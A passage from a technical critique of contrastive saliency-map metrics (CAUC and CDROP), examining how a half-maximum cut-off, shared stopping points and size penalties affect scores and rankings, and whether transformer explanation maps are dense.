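A cut-off set at half the maximum can make the score unstable. The cut-off depends only on the highest pixel, so small changes in the map, such as random noise, can change the score a great deal. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warns that dividing maps by their maximum adds variance to comparisons between them, since extreme values vary more from sample to sample than values nearer the middle. For draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum also grows with the sample size. The warning was about distances between maps, but it applies equally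 to this cut-off.

Suppose a map contained only independent, normally distributed noise around zero. With 196 values, the highest would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 9% of the values would reach half of that. With 50,176 values, the highest would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 2% would reach half of that. The δ-salient share would therefore be much smaller on the finer grid. The effect would be weaker in real maps because their neighbouring pixels are not independent.

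A shift in the cut-off matters only if some pixels have values close to it. If the highest value of the round spot rose by 10% and nothing else changed, the count would fall by about 240 pixels, or 14%. Raising the background by 0.01 adds more than 40,000 pixels when it starts at 0.49, but only about 25 when it starts at zero. The fourth step of the objection is therefore right about maps with many values near half the maximum. Dense maps are more at risk because they have more non-zero pixels that could be near the cut-off, but a dense map whose background is far below the cut-off is stable.

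$n_\delta$ can change abruptly when an explanation method scores patches instead of individual pixels. A common type of transformer divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so such a method produces only 14 × 14 = 196 values. If a program fills each patch with its value without smoothing, $n_\delta$ moves in steps of 256 pixels. While the contrastive score is still at 0.8, one more patch adds 256 × 0.8 / 50,176, or about 0.004, to CAUC. The average CAUC scores in the main test by Xie and colleagues ranged from about 0.003 to 0.008, so a single patch that crosses the cut-off can matter as much as the choice of method.

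Smoothing gives smaller steps but adds another arbitrary choice. If one patch in a map is 1 and all the others are zero, filling the patch with its value gives 256 δ-salient pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches, gives about 180 under a common convention, even though the network's evidence is the same.

Convolutional networks can also produce coarse grids. For the second stage of their Grad-CAM maps, Xie and colleagues used a ResNet50 layer that has 14 by 14 positions for an image of this size. Their count of 2,377 is not a multiple of 256, the number of pixels per position, so they presumably interpolated the maps.

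### A cut-off at zero

Lowering δ makes the count less dependent on the maximum. When δ is positive but small enough, every pixel with a positive value passes, and the count depends only on how many values are zero. Squaring the map, taking square roots or adding a stray bright pixel to the spot then makes little difference. If δ is exactly zero, the rule as written also lets the zero-valued pixels through.

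Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, use such a count in their Compact Activation Score. Their method explains which small part of a bird or dog led a network to confuse two similar classes, and the score rewards maps that cover little of the image:

$$\xi = C \times \frac{P_T}{P_A}.$$

Here $P_A$ is the number of non-zero elements in the fine-grained map, and $P_T$ is the total number of elements in the network's feature map. $C$ is the sum of the fine-grained map's activation divided by a normalised sum for the whole feature map. A higher score is better. The formula involves no deletion, so the score measures how concentrated a map is but not whether the network depends on the highlighted part. Zhang and colleagues tested that separately with insertion and deletion.

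This score literally assumes many zeros, though saying the same of CAUC overstates the case against it. Suppose a feature map has 49 elements and the fine-grained map is non-zero in 7 of them, so the ratio $P_T/P_A$ is 7. Adding a millionth to each of the other 42 elements lowers the ratio to 1 and the score to about a seventh of what it was, although no viewer could see the difference. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* describes a program that adds a tiny random value to every pixel to break up large areas of equal value. That is harmless when each distinct value serves as a threshold, but it would make a count of non-zero elements useless.

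Zhang and colleagues compute their maps by subtracting one set of features from another and clipping the negative values, so these maps should contain zeros. Many of the methods they compare with do not work this way. On photographs of birds with ResNet50, they report a Compact Activation Score of 9.53 for their own method, 6.02 for RISE and 4.58 for Grad-CAM. An unprocessed RISE map has positive values everywhere, which would make the area ratio 1, so $C$ would have to be about 6 to produce the reported score. Either $C$ can be far above 1, or the small values were set to zero before the count. We cannot tell which from the formula, so part of the gap between the methods may come from how each map got its zeros.

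A relative threshold of one half is unaffected by tiny background values but sensitive to the value of the highest pixel. Using a cut-off at zero, which counts every non-zero value, removes that sensitivity but lets tiny background values change the count. If a dense map has no exact zeros, the count is always the whole image.

### Should the values decide?

The relative threshold has a reasonable defence. Someone who sees a heatmap in which one pixel is far brighter than the rest will take that pixel to be far more important. A fair test would delete that pixel and check whether the prediction collapses. If it doesn't, the heatmap was misleading and deserves a poor score. Deletion AUC cannot detect this, as Gomez and colleagues complained. On this view, $n_\delta$ should depend on the values, because deleting the same number of pixels for every map would not penalise maps that exaggerate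 differences in importance.

The defence works better for CDROP than for CAUC. A map with one stray bright pixel gets a low CDROP, because deleting one pixel rarely lowers the contrastive score by much. Its full CAUC sum has only one term, so the sum is almost zero, which counts as nearly perfect. The shared stopping point that Xie and colleagues use would prevent this, but all the other maps would then be tested on only one pixel too.

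The defence also requires that a value of zero mean no contribution and that 0.5 mean half the contribution of 1.0. LRP maps come close to meeting both conditions, since their values are shares of the network's output. Unscaled RISE maps fail the first condition because of their background. Squaring the values or applying softmax breaks the second, even in a map that met it before.

Even when both conditions hold, the relative threshold depends only on how each pixel compares with the highest one, not on how much the lower pixels contribute together. In the ten-pixel map with the raised top value, the values add up to 6.5, and the top pixel accounts for 2.0, or 31%. If the values are shares of the evidence, the map assigns 69% of it to the other nine pixels, and neither metric tests any of them.

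The defence is strongest when the question is what a viewer will notice. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* treats scaling for the human eye and scaling for comparison as different goals, and accepts the maximum as suitable for the first. Half the maximum is then a plausible, if arbitrary, threshold for what looks bright, provided the pixels are counted using the same values that are displayed. In a min–max scaled heatmap of the original ten pixels, five are in the bright half, but a metric using the unscaled values would delete six.

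## Why scores from different maps cannot be compared

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues object to the threshold and therefore conclude that scores compare poorly across maps whose values are spread differently. For CAUC, this conclusion follows from the formula, whether or not the maps are dense.

### Fewer pixels, lower score

None of the $n_\delta$ contrastive scores in the CAUC sum can exceed 1. If $\bar s$ is their average and $n$ is the number of pixels in the image, then

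$$\text{CAUC} = \frac{n_\delta}{n}\,\bar s \;\le\; \frac{n_\delta}{n}.$$

Only $\bar s$ depends on how the classifier responds to the deletions. The other factor is the share of the image that passes the cut-off, which anyone can work out from the map without running the classifier.

The share of pixels that are δ-salient can affect a map's CAUC more than the classifier's response does. Two of the maps for the cello photograph had 2,377 and 12,402 δ-salient pixels. The image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176, so their CAUCs cannot exceed 0.047 and 0.247 respectively. Suppose the smaller map were worthless, so that deleting its pixels left the contrastive score at its initial 0.82. Its CAUC would be 0.039. If the first few deletions from the larger map halved the contrastive score, which then stayed at 0.41, that map's CAUC would be 0.10. A lower CAUC is better, so the worthless map would rank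 above the larger one.

The same fault appears even when the ranking doesn't change. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping terms from the end lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Squaring the values of the ten-pixel map in the previous section cut the number of δ-salient pixels from six to three. This would improve the map's CAUC, even though the classifier would receive the same damaged images in the same order.

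### A stopping point that depends on the other maps

When Xie and colleagues proposed the metric, they noted that "CAUC scores computed over different numbers of pixels are not comparable". They therefore stop every sum at the smallest $n_\delta$ among the maps being compared. All the sums then have the same number of terms, so a map gains no advantage from having few δ-salient pixels.

Elisha and colleagues don't mention this rule in their criticism or state where they stopped the sums for their own table of CAUC scores. They may still have followed it. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, their scores for five explanation methods range only from 0.00316 to 0.00346, and $n_\delta$ would probably differ by much more than that between methods.

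Under this rule, a map's score depends on which other maps are in the comparison. Xie and colleagues give the two-stage Grad-CAM map for "cello rather than violin" a CAUC of 0.023 in their paper and 0.0153 in the supplement. The paper compares the map with two others that have more δ-salient pixels, so the sum covers all 2,377 of the map's own. The supplement compares it with maps built by other methods, including a RISE map with only 1,223 δ-salient pixels, so the sum stops at 1,223 pixels. A note under the supplement's figure gives this reason for the lower score.

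The two values are consistent. They imply that the contrastive score averaged 0.63 over the first 1,223 terms and 0.49 over all 2,377, so it averaged about 0.33 over the last 1,154. That fits well with the map's CDROP of 0.505, which means the score had fallen from 0.82 to about 0.32 by the end. This agreement also supports the assumption that the image had 50,176 pixels.

The CAUC of 0.0902 printed in the supplement for the RISE map of the cello cannot be right, because a sum of 1,223 terms divided by 50,176 cannot exceed about 0.024. The most likely explanation is a missing zero. A value of 0.00902 would mean an average contrastive score of 0.37, which is plausible for a curve that starts at 0.82 and ends at 0.13. It would also make the RISE map the best of the four on CAUC, as it is on CDROP, instead of by far the worst.

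The averages over 10,000 images change in the same way. Xie and colleagues tested their two-stage method in two experiments, one comparing it with other ways of contrasting classes and one varying the base method that produces the ordinary maps. The table gives the average CAUC of the two-stage maps in thousandths.

| Network and base method | Against other ways of contrasting | Against other base methods | Change |
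|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 5.78 | 3.11 | −46% |
| ResNet50, RISE | 4.08 | 3.07 | −25% |
| GoogleNet, Grad-CAM | 4.47 | 1.80 | −60% |
| GoogleNet, RISE | 2.78 | 1.72 | −38% |

The RISE rows are the clearest evidence that the stopping point caused the change. A map's CDROP doesn't depend on the other maps, and the CDROP of the RISE maps is identical in the two comparisons, at 0.0897 for ResNet50 and 0.0832 for GoogleNet. The CDROP of the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet50 is 0.0821 in one comparison and 0.0801 in the other, so some small detail of the Grad-CAM runs probably changed as well, but this 2% difference is far too small to explain a 46% fall in CAUC.

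In the first column, the ResNet50 CAUC scores for RISE and Grad-CAM come from separate comparisons with different stopping points, so the 29% lower score for RISE is misleading. When both methods stop at the same point, as in the second column, the gap is about 1%.

The rule also sets a separate stopping point for each image, so some images can count more than others. An image where the smallest $n_\delta$ is 4,000 can add at most 0.08 to the total before averaging, while one where it is 200 can add at most 0.004. The average therefore depends mostly on images for which every method produced a broad map.

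### How a third map reverses a ranking

A shared stopping point can change which map scores better, which is more harmful than lowering all the scores in proportion. Suppose maps A and B each have four δ-salient pixels, and the contrastive score for the intact image is 0.9. As the pixels of map A are deleted, the next three scores are 0.85, 0.3 and 0.1. For map B they are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. The table gives the sums, which can stand in for CAUC because both would be divided by the same $n$.

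| Terms in the sum | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.50 | B |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.00 | B |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.45 | A |

Map A scores better than map B when only those two are compared. If someone adds a map C with two δ-salient pixels, every sum stops after two terms and B scores better. C could be a poor map with two stray bright pixels. If C had only one δ-salient pixel, all the maps would tie, because every sum would stop after the first term, which is the score of the intact image.

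Map B locates some of the evidence immediately, while map A eventually locates more of it. A researcher might have good reasons to care about either, and those reasons should determine where the test stops. Under the rule, the stopping point instead depends on the brightest pixels of whichever map has the fewest δ-salient pixels.

The mean-ranks test, a common way of comparing algorithms, has the same fault. It ranks all the algorithms on each data set, averages each algorithm's ranks, and checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) showed that the result for two algorithms depends on which others are in the experiment. In one of its examples, two algorithms each beat the other on ten of 20 data sets, by the same margin. Compared alone, they show no difference. When three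 more algorithms are added, the two algorithms' average ranks become 2 and 3.5, and the difference becomes statistically significant.

This also happens with real data. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 54 data sets and compared two of them, naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes, alongside each possible pair of the other five. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten cases, although their accuracies were the same in all ten. Benavoli and colleagues also warn that researchers can exaggerate a new algorithm's lead over a rival by including several weaker versions of the new algorithm in the comparison. With CAUC, adding a baseline that produces sharply peaked maps could have a similar effect, even unintentionally.

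Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared. The equivalent for CAUC would be to compare maps in pairs and stop at the smaller $n_\delta$ of each pair. Map C could then no longer affect the comparison between A and B.

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, leaving no best map. Suppose map C has contrastive scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which total 1.60. The map with the lower total wins each comparison. Map A beats map B over four terms (2.15 to 2.45), and map B beats map C over two terms (1.50 to 1.60), but map C beats map A over two terms (1.60 to 1.75).

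*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which is about ranking AI models by several criteria at once, treats both faults as signs of a flawed benchmark. A ranking should not contradict itself, and adding or removing a model C should not change the order of A and B. In one example, which ranks models by their average position for accuracy, time and length on world history questions, adding Llama-2 changes the order near the top. Stopping all CAUC sums at the smallest $n_\delta$ breaks the rule about adding a model, and stopping them pair by pair breaks the rule against contradiction. Choosing the number of deletions before computing any maps would avoid both faults. *Finer-CAM* (2025) does this in a contrastive test that masks a pre-defined percentage of the pixels.

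### What the CDROP penalty does to the cello maps

CDROP needs no shared stopping point, but it divides the fall in the contrastive score by a penalty for size. Multiplying a published CDROP by its penalty therefore recovers the fall itself. For the three Grad-CAM maps of the cello, again assuming 50,176 pixels, this gives:

| Map | δ-salient pixels | CDROP | Penalty | Fall in contrastive score |
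|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 2,377 (4.7%) | 0.505 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Contrast with all other top classes | 7,686 (15.3%) | 0.364 | 2.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | 12,402 (24.7%) | 0.309 | 2.57 | 0.79 |

Ranking the three maps by the size of the fall reverses their ranking by CDROP. The unpenalised fall favours large maps, because deleting a quarter of the picture could ruin the prediction even if the map had chosen the pixels badly. Ranking first by this measure therefore doesn't make the ordinary map the best of the three.

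The penalty, however, made it impossible for the other two maps to match the two-stage map's CDROP of 0.505. The contrastive score of the intact image is 0.82, so it cannot fall by more than that. With a penalty of 2.57, the ordinary map's CDROP could not have exceeded 0.32. The limit for the map that contrasts cello with all the other top classes was 0.41. Both maps would have lost even if deleting their pixels had reduced the contrastive score to zero.

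The CAUC values are better evidence for the two-stage map, at 0.023 for that map and 0.033 for each of the others. If Xie and colleagues followed their own rule here, all three sums stopped at 2,377 terms, and the contrastive score averaged 0.49 for the two-stage map and 0.70 for the other two. The maps would then have been compared over the same number of deletions, with a clearly better result for the two-stage map.

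Removing the penalty also changes the order of the four two-stage maps in Xie and colleagues' supplement. By CDROP, the order is RISE (0.694), Grad-CAM (0.505), LIME (0.470) and MWP (0.461). By the fall alone, it is RISE (0.69), MWP (0.68), LIME (0.55) and Grad-CAM (0.51), so Grad-CAM and MWP swap places. RISE comes first with or without the penalty because its map has the fewest δ-salient pixels and produces the largest fall. Ranking the other three requires deciding how many extra pixels a larger fall is worth.

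Because the penalty starts at 5% of the image, making a map smaller than that does not reduce the denominator. A map with 100 δ-salient pixels has the same denominator as one with 2,500, but far fewer pixels are deleted to lower its contrastive score. As long as further deletions keep lowering that score, flattening a small map's values until about 5% of the pixels passed the cut-off would therefore improve its CDROP.

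Elisha and colleagues were surprised that Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers of a network, had the best CAUC in their tests but only the third-best CDROP. They suggest that CDROP may undervalue focused maps by "penalizing sparse attributions". But the penalty applies only to maps with many δ-salient pixels. If the maps were as focused as they describe, a more likely explanation is that the metric deleted too few pixels to produce a large fall.

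### Is a shorter explanation a better one?

Xie and colleagues could reply that they added the penalty to favour small maps. Without it, a completely flat map would score best, because the metric would delete the whole image.

Other researchers have built size into their metrics for similar reasons. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for the smallest region that lets a classifier recognise an object with confidence. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, give it to the classifier, and compute

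$$\log\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr) - \log(p),$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. A lower score is better. The metric has the same 5% floor as CDROP, which Dabkowski and Gal added to keep the score stable for very small areas.

The two metrics penalize size differently. In Dabkowski and Gal's metric, a rectangle three times as large needs three times the probability to get the same score, as long as both rectangles are above the floor. For CDROP, going from 5% to 15% of the image only doubles the required fall. Neither penalty is based on an experiment on what viewers find useful, and a different penalty could change the ranking of methods.

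Tests that keep the highlighted region instead of deleting it show why a metric may need a term for the region's size. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens pixels with low map values, and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tests a useless map of nearly all ones, called Fake-CAM, and reports an Average Drop of less than 0.4%. The paper therefore combines Average Drop with measures of how much of the image the map highlights and how consistent the map is. Fake-CAM gets almost zero on the combined score, ADCC.

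A size term doesn't rule out every trick. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the map's ADCC was comparable to those of real explanation methods, probably because the map is only half full by the size term's measure, while the classifier can still recognise a picture at half brightness. CDROP would handle this map better, because all but one of its pixels reach half the maximum, which gives a penalty of 4.39. But if the value were 0.49 instead of 0.5, only one pixel would reach that threshold, and the contrastive score would hardly fall.

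Domeniconi and colleagues also offer some evidence that a mixed score can work. They replaced Average Drop in ADCC with ROAD, a deletion test that uses only the ranking of the pixels, and called the result ARCC. They trained networks to recognise coloured shapes on busy backgrounds, a task for which the correct map is known. ARCC correlated more closely with the accuracy of the maps than any other metric they tried. On a second synthetic data set, FunnyBirds, it did about as well as ROAD alone. But many of the shapes in the first data set were very small, which would favour any metric that gives small maps higher scores.

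Because CDROP combines faithfulness and size, very different maps can get the same score. Suppose one map for the cello marks 5% of the image, and deleting those pixels halves the contrastive score from 0.82 to 0.41. Another marks 15%, and deleting those pixels brings the score to zero. Both have a CDROP of 0.41. An engineer who wants to know everything the network relied on would prefer the larger map, and someone who needs a quick explanation might prefer the smaller one, but neither could tell the maps apart by their CDROP scores.

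Reporting faithfulness and size separately would solve this. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses a deletion curve for faithfulness and a separate score for complexity. Gomez and colleagues also measure a map's concentration separately, by dividing its highest value by its mean. Xie and colleagues report $n_\delta$ alongside CDROP for the cello maps and for the comparison of base methods, but not in their main results. Even with an average $n_\delta$, readers could not recover the average fall, because each map's fall is divided by its own penalty before averaging.

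## Whether transformer and localised maps are dense, and what the published results show

A relative cut-off can fail on some dense maps, but this matters only if real methods produce such maps. Elisha and colleagues write that the assumption of many zeros is "often violated in some of the transformer-based and localized explanation methods". They give no measurements or references to support this claim, and they don't define "localized".

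"Localised" could mean at least three things. It could describe maps that highlight a compact area, as it does for one version of a transformer method in *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, which shares three authors with *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. It could refer to Grad-CAM and related methods, since the original Grad-CAM paper has "gradient-based localization" in its title. Or it could mean methods that test one small area at a time, such as occlusion, which slides a grey square over the image and records how far the probability falls. Only the third meaning gives a clear reason to expect few zeros, because covering almost any part of an image changes the output slightly. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero in its last step, and a map that highlights a compact area could have any number of zeros outside it.

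### Where zeros survive in a transformer

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, represents each of an image's 196 patches as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token gathers information for the final prediction. In each of the network's 12 layers, 12 attention heads compute weights that determine how much each token draws on every other. A softmax produces these weights, so they are all positive.

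Attention rollout combines the weights across layers. As *Does Explainability Transfer?* sets it out, the calculation is

$$R_L = \tfrac12\,(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where $A_L$ holds the attention weights of layer $L$, averaged over the heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the information that each token carries over unchanged. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix. Because every entry of $A_L$ is positive, every patch gets a positive value, and the raw map has no zeros at all.

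Averaging the heads also tends to flatten the map. If 12 heads each concentrated on a different twelfth of the image, their average would be uniform. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports a milder case in a specially trained variant of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images. The variant's individual heads had more concentrated attention than the original model's, but their average was spread across much of the image.

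Elisha and colleagues use the name "Rollout" for Gradient Rollout, a variant that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before averaging. Gradients can be negative, and the formula in the supplement on Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) includes no clipping. The values can therefore have either sign and would be exactly zero only by coincidence.

Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021, do clip negative values. The first multiplies gradients by relevance scores passed back through the network, and the second multiplies them by the attention weights. Both set negative products to zero in each layer, then average the heads and combine the layers. An average over 12 heads is zero only if all 12 clipped products are zero. If each product were negative half the time, independently of the others, that would happen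 once in 4,096 cases. Real heads are not independent, but zeros from early clipping can still easily disappear when the heads are averaged and the layers combined, much as they do in deconvolution.

Grad-CAM for transformers arranges the patch tokens in a grid, adds up each token's features with weights based on the gradients, and sets negative values to zero. These zeros remain because no later step mixes the patches, apart from some blending at the edges when a program enlarges the map. Clipping can even set every value to zero. *TrOCR for Medieval HTR* (2026), a study of a transformer that reads handwriting, shows a case in which Grad-CAM produced an all-zero map. The cut-off at half the maximum would then be zero, so the rule as written would count every pixel as δ-salient and delete the whole image.

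Elisha and colleagues leave out this final clipping in their worked example of a contrastive Grad-CAM map, because they consider negative values informative when two classes are compared. Their version would usually be dense, whereas a clipped version could be sparse. CAUC and CDROP would nevertheless be the same for both. Negative values and zeros alike fall below half of a positive maximum, so clipping changes neither the δ-salient pixels nor their order. (Min–max scaling before the cut-off would break this equality, because it would shift the two maps by different amounts.)

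The network's activation function may also matter. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) studies networks that use ReLU, and speculates that most of their internal signals, and therefore most importance scores, are zero. Standard vision transformers use GELU, a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that Elisha and colleagues also tested, uses GELU too, so any difference in zeros caused by the activation function would not be a difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

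### How concentrated the values are

The best available measurements come from *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which applies 13 explanation methods to eight networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measures concentration with a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. *Smaller is Better* (2025) gives the formula for a saliency map as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_j v_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

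where $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the map's $d$ values. $G$ is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if a single pixel holds everything.

The share of zero-valued pixels in a map can't exceed its coefficient $G$. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero and the rest are equal, $G$ is exactly $z$, and any inequality among the rest makes $G$ larger. A map with a coefficient below 0.5 must therefore be dense. Likewise, the average share of zeros over many maps can't exceed their average coefficient.

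| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.126 | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.344 | 0.406 | 0.297 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.366 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.461 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.616 | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.692 | – |
| LIME | 0.760 | 0.870 | 0.864 |

(SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up as the image fades in from a blank one. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for attention layers. Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows.)

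Rollout maps had zeros in at most 13% of their pixels on average, so Elisha and colleagues are right that maps are dense for at least one kind of transformer method. For Grad-CAM and AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, the upper limit is about 70%, which leaves open whether those maps are dense or sparse. The benchmark doesn't include Transformer Attribution, Generic Attention Explainability or Gradient Rollout, three of the five methods that Elisha and colleagues used on transformers.

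How concentrated a map was usually depended more on the method than on the network, and the figures don't support a general contrast between transformers and convolutional networks. Of the 11 methods that work on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, nine gave more concentrated maps on the transformer. Occlusion and RISE were the exceptions, both by small margins. Results also varied among transformers. The coefficient for Grad-CAM was 0.338 on PVT-v2, which shrinks part of its attention calculation to save time, and 0.752 on EfficientViT-B2, which replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation.

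*Does Explainability Transfer?* warns against ranking methods by these coefficients. LIME scores whole segments of the image and Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid, so their maps can look more concentrated than a pixel-by-pixel gradient map just because their units are larger. Comparing networks under the same method is safer but still imperfect, because Grad-CAM uses a 14 by 14 grid on ViT-B/16 and a 7 by 7 grid on several other transformers, where each cell covers 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image.

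The coefficient also doesn't determine how many pixels a metric would delete. In the earlier example of 196 patches, with one at 1 and the rest all at 0.4 or all at 0.5, $G$ is below 0.01 in both cases, but the metric deletes one patch in the first and the whole image in the second. Showing that a map is dense, or even flat, therefore doesn't show that the metric would delete too little of it.

A transformer can also have maps that suit the cut-off well. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searched for the smallest part of an image that preserves a network's output when distorted or blurred content replaces the rest. Their method, SEAMS, adjusts a mask over 2,000 steps, with a penalty on the mask's budget $\alpha$:

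$$M = \min\!\left(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)}\right),$$

where $u$ is a positive number for each pixel. Pixels compete for a fixed total, so most end up close to either 0 or 1. For class probabilities on ViT-B/16, the average budget over ten images was 0.015. The mean of a mask cannot exceed its budget, and each pixel at or above 0.5 contributes at least 0.5 to the total. If the masks peak at 1, at most 3% of the image on average can therefore pass the cut-off.

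Trędowicz and colleagues call these masks sparse, but $u$ comes from a function that is always positive, so the masks are technically dense, with no exact zeros apart from rounding. The cut-off still works because almost all the background lies far below it. The budgets were similar for the two kinds of network, at 0.015 and 0.017 for two transformers and 0.010 and 0.012 for two ConvNeXt networks. Changing the aim had a much larger effect than changing the kind of network. Preserving the whole class token instead of the class probability raised the budget for ViT-B/16 to 0.113.

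### A limit from the average value

Gomez and colleagues proposed a measure that relates more directly to the cut-off. After min–max scaling, they divide the map's highest value by its mean:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{S'_{\max}}{S'_{\text{mean}}} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}.$$

Despite its name, Sparsity measures how far the peak rises above the average and doesn't count zeros. It does limit the number of δ-salient pixels. If a share $q$ of the scaled map's pixels reaches 0.5, those pixels alone bring the mean to at least $q/2$. The mean is 1/Sparsity, so

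$$q \le \frac{2}{\text{Sparsity}}.$$

For photographs of birds, Gomez and colleagues report Sparsity values from 2.18 for ProtoPNet to 16.02 for BR-NPA, two networks that produce maps as part of making a prediction. Among the methods that explain an already trained ResNet50, Grad-CAM had 5.28, Score-CAM 5.96, RISE 6.63 and Ablation-CAM 8.54. In a single map with a Sparsity of 2.18, at most 92% of the pixels could pass the cut-off. The limit is 38% at 5.28 and 12% at 16.02.

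The published values are averages over many images, so these limits don't apply to the average map. Suppose one map has a Sparsity of 2 and another has 14. Their average of 8 would suggest a limit of 25%, but the separate limits are 100% and 14%, which average 57%. The limit can also be loose. The round spot in the earlier example has a Sparsity of about 20 and a limit of 10%, but only 3.5% of its pixels are above half the maximum. Sparsity also gives no useful lower limit, since a map with any Sparsity could have only one such pixel.

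RISE's Sparsity of 6.63 casts doubt on its coefficient of 0.03 in the Gini table. That Sparsity suggests a typical mean of around 0.15 after scaling, with a clear peak above a low background, which would give a Gini coefficient far above 0.03. *Does Explainability Transfer?* states that it min–max scaled every map, but a coefficient of 0.03 would then require nearly all the pixels to have almost the same value, with only a few near 0 and 1. That is unlikely for RISE, whose maps are smooth. An unscaled RISE map, with its high positive background, would fit that coefficient much better. If the maps were unscaled, nearly every pixel would probably pass a cut-off at half the maximum, and the metric would delete far too much.

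Gomez and colleagues' table gives a useful range for convolutional networks, but it includes no vision transformers, so it doesn't test the claim about transformers.

### Maps that are both dense and peaked

A dense map loses too few pixels when a few extreme values raise the cut-off above all the others. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such maps in its comparison of six methods on six networks. Maps from IDGI, a relative of Integrated Gradients, had much of their total value in a few isolated pixels, surrounded by many small variations. The extreme pixels made the Gini coefficient high even though the maps looked busy. Elisha and colleagues' objection depends on maps like these, but IDGI is a gradient method that isn't specific to transformers.

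Transformers may have their own source of extreme values. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers often develop a few tokens with unusually large internal values. These tokens tend to be in plain background areas, and the network seems to use them to store information about the whole image. They also appear as bright spots in attention maps. Darcet and colleagues largely removed them by adding spare tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch.

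Suppose two of the 196 patches in a rollout map had a value of 1 and the rest had 0.1. Only those two would pass the cut-off, so the metric would delete 512 pixels, about 1% of the image, and leave 91% of the map's total value untested. If the two patches were in the sky behind a bird, deleting them might hardly change the contrastive score.

It is unclear how often this happens in saliency maps, because a large token need not receive a large saliency value. Methods that multiply attention by gradients can suppress an outlier token if the prediction doesn't depend on it, whereas plain rollout cannot. To display its transformer maps, *LibraGrad* (2024) clips negative values and then divides by the 99th percentile, because the maximum "can be sensitive to outliers". With 196 patches, this keeps the top one or two values from setting the scale. This is a precaution for drawing heatmaps and doesn't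 measure how common the problem is.

### The published CAUC and CDROP scores

Elisha and colleagues report CAUC and CDROP for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt on photographs from ImageNet, COCO and VOC. They give no CAUC or CDROP scores for a transformer in the paper or its appendix, although in both they test two transformers with their own metrics. The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet are typical. Deletion and CDROP are in hundredths and CAUC is in thousandths.

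| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CAUC (lower is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 |

CAUC ranks the five methods in the same order as ordinary deletion for both networks on all three collections. CDROP also gives the same order in all six cases, with Score-CAM first, Grad-CAM second and IIA third. If the cut-off made average scores erratic, some of these rankings would probably change.

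This is only moderate evidence against the objection. The six comparisons use the same five methods, and averages over many images can hide large errors on single maps. Elisha and colleagues state that their differences are statistically significant, but they don't report how much the scores varied between images. The agreement between CAUC and deletion is also unsurprising, since the contrastive score mostly follows the probability of the explained class. The differences in CAUC are much smaller, with the highest score 9% above the lowest, compared with 78% for deletion.

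The results also may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* ranked methods by how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, and compared the rankings between networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The test measured localisation and involved no deletion, but its result is a good reason to test transformers directly.

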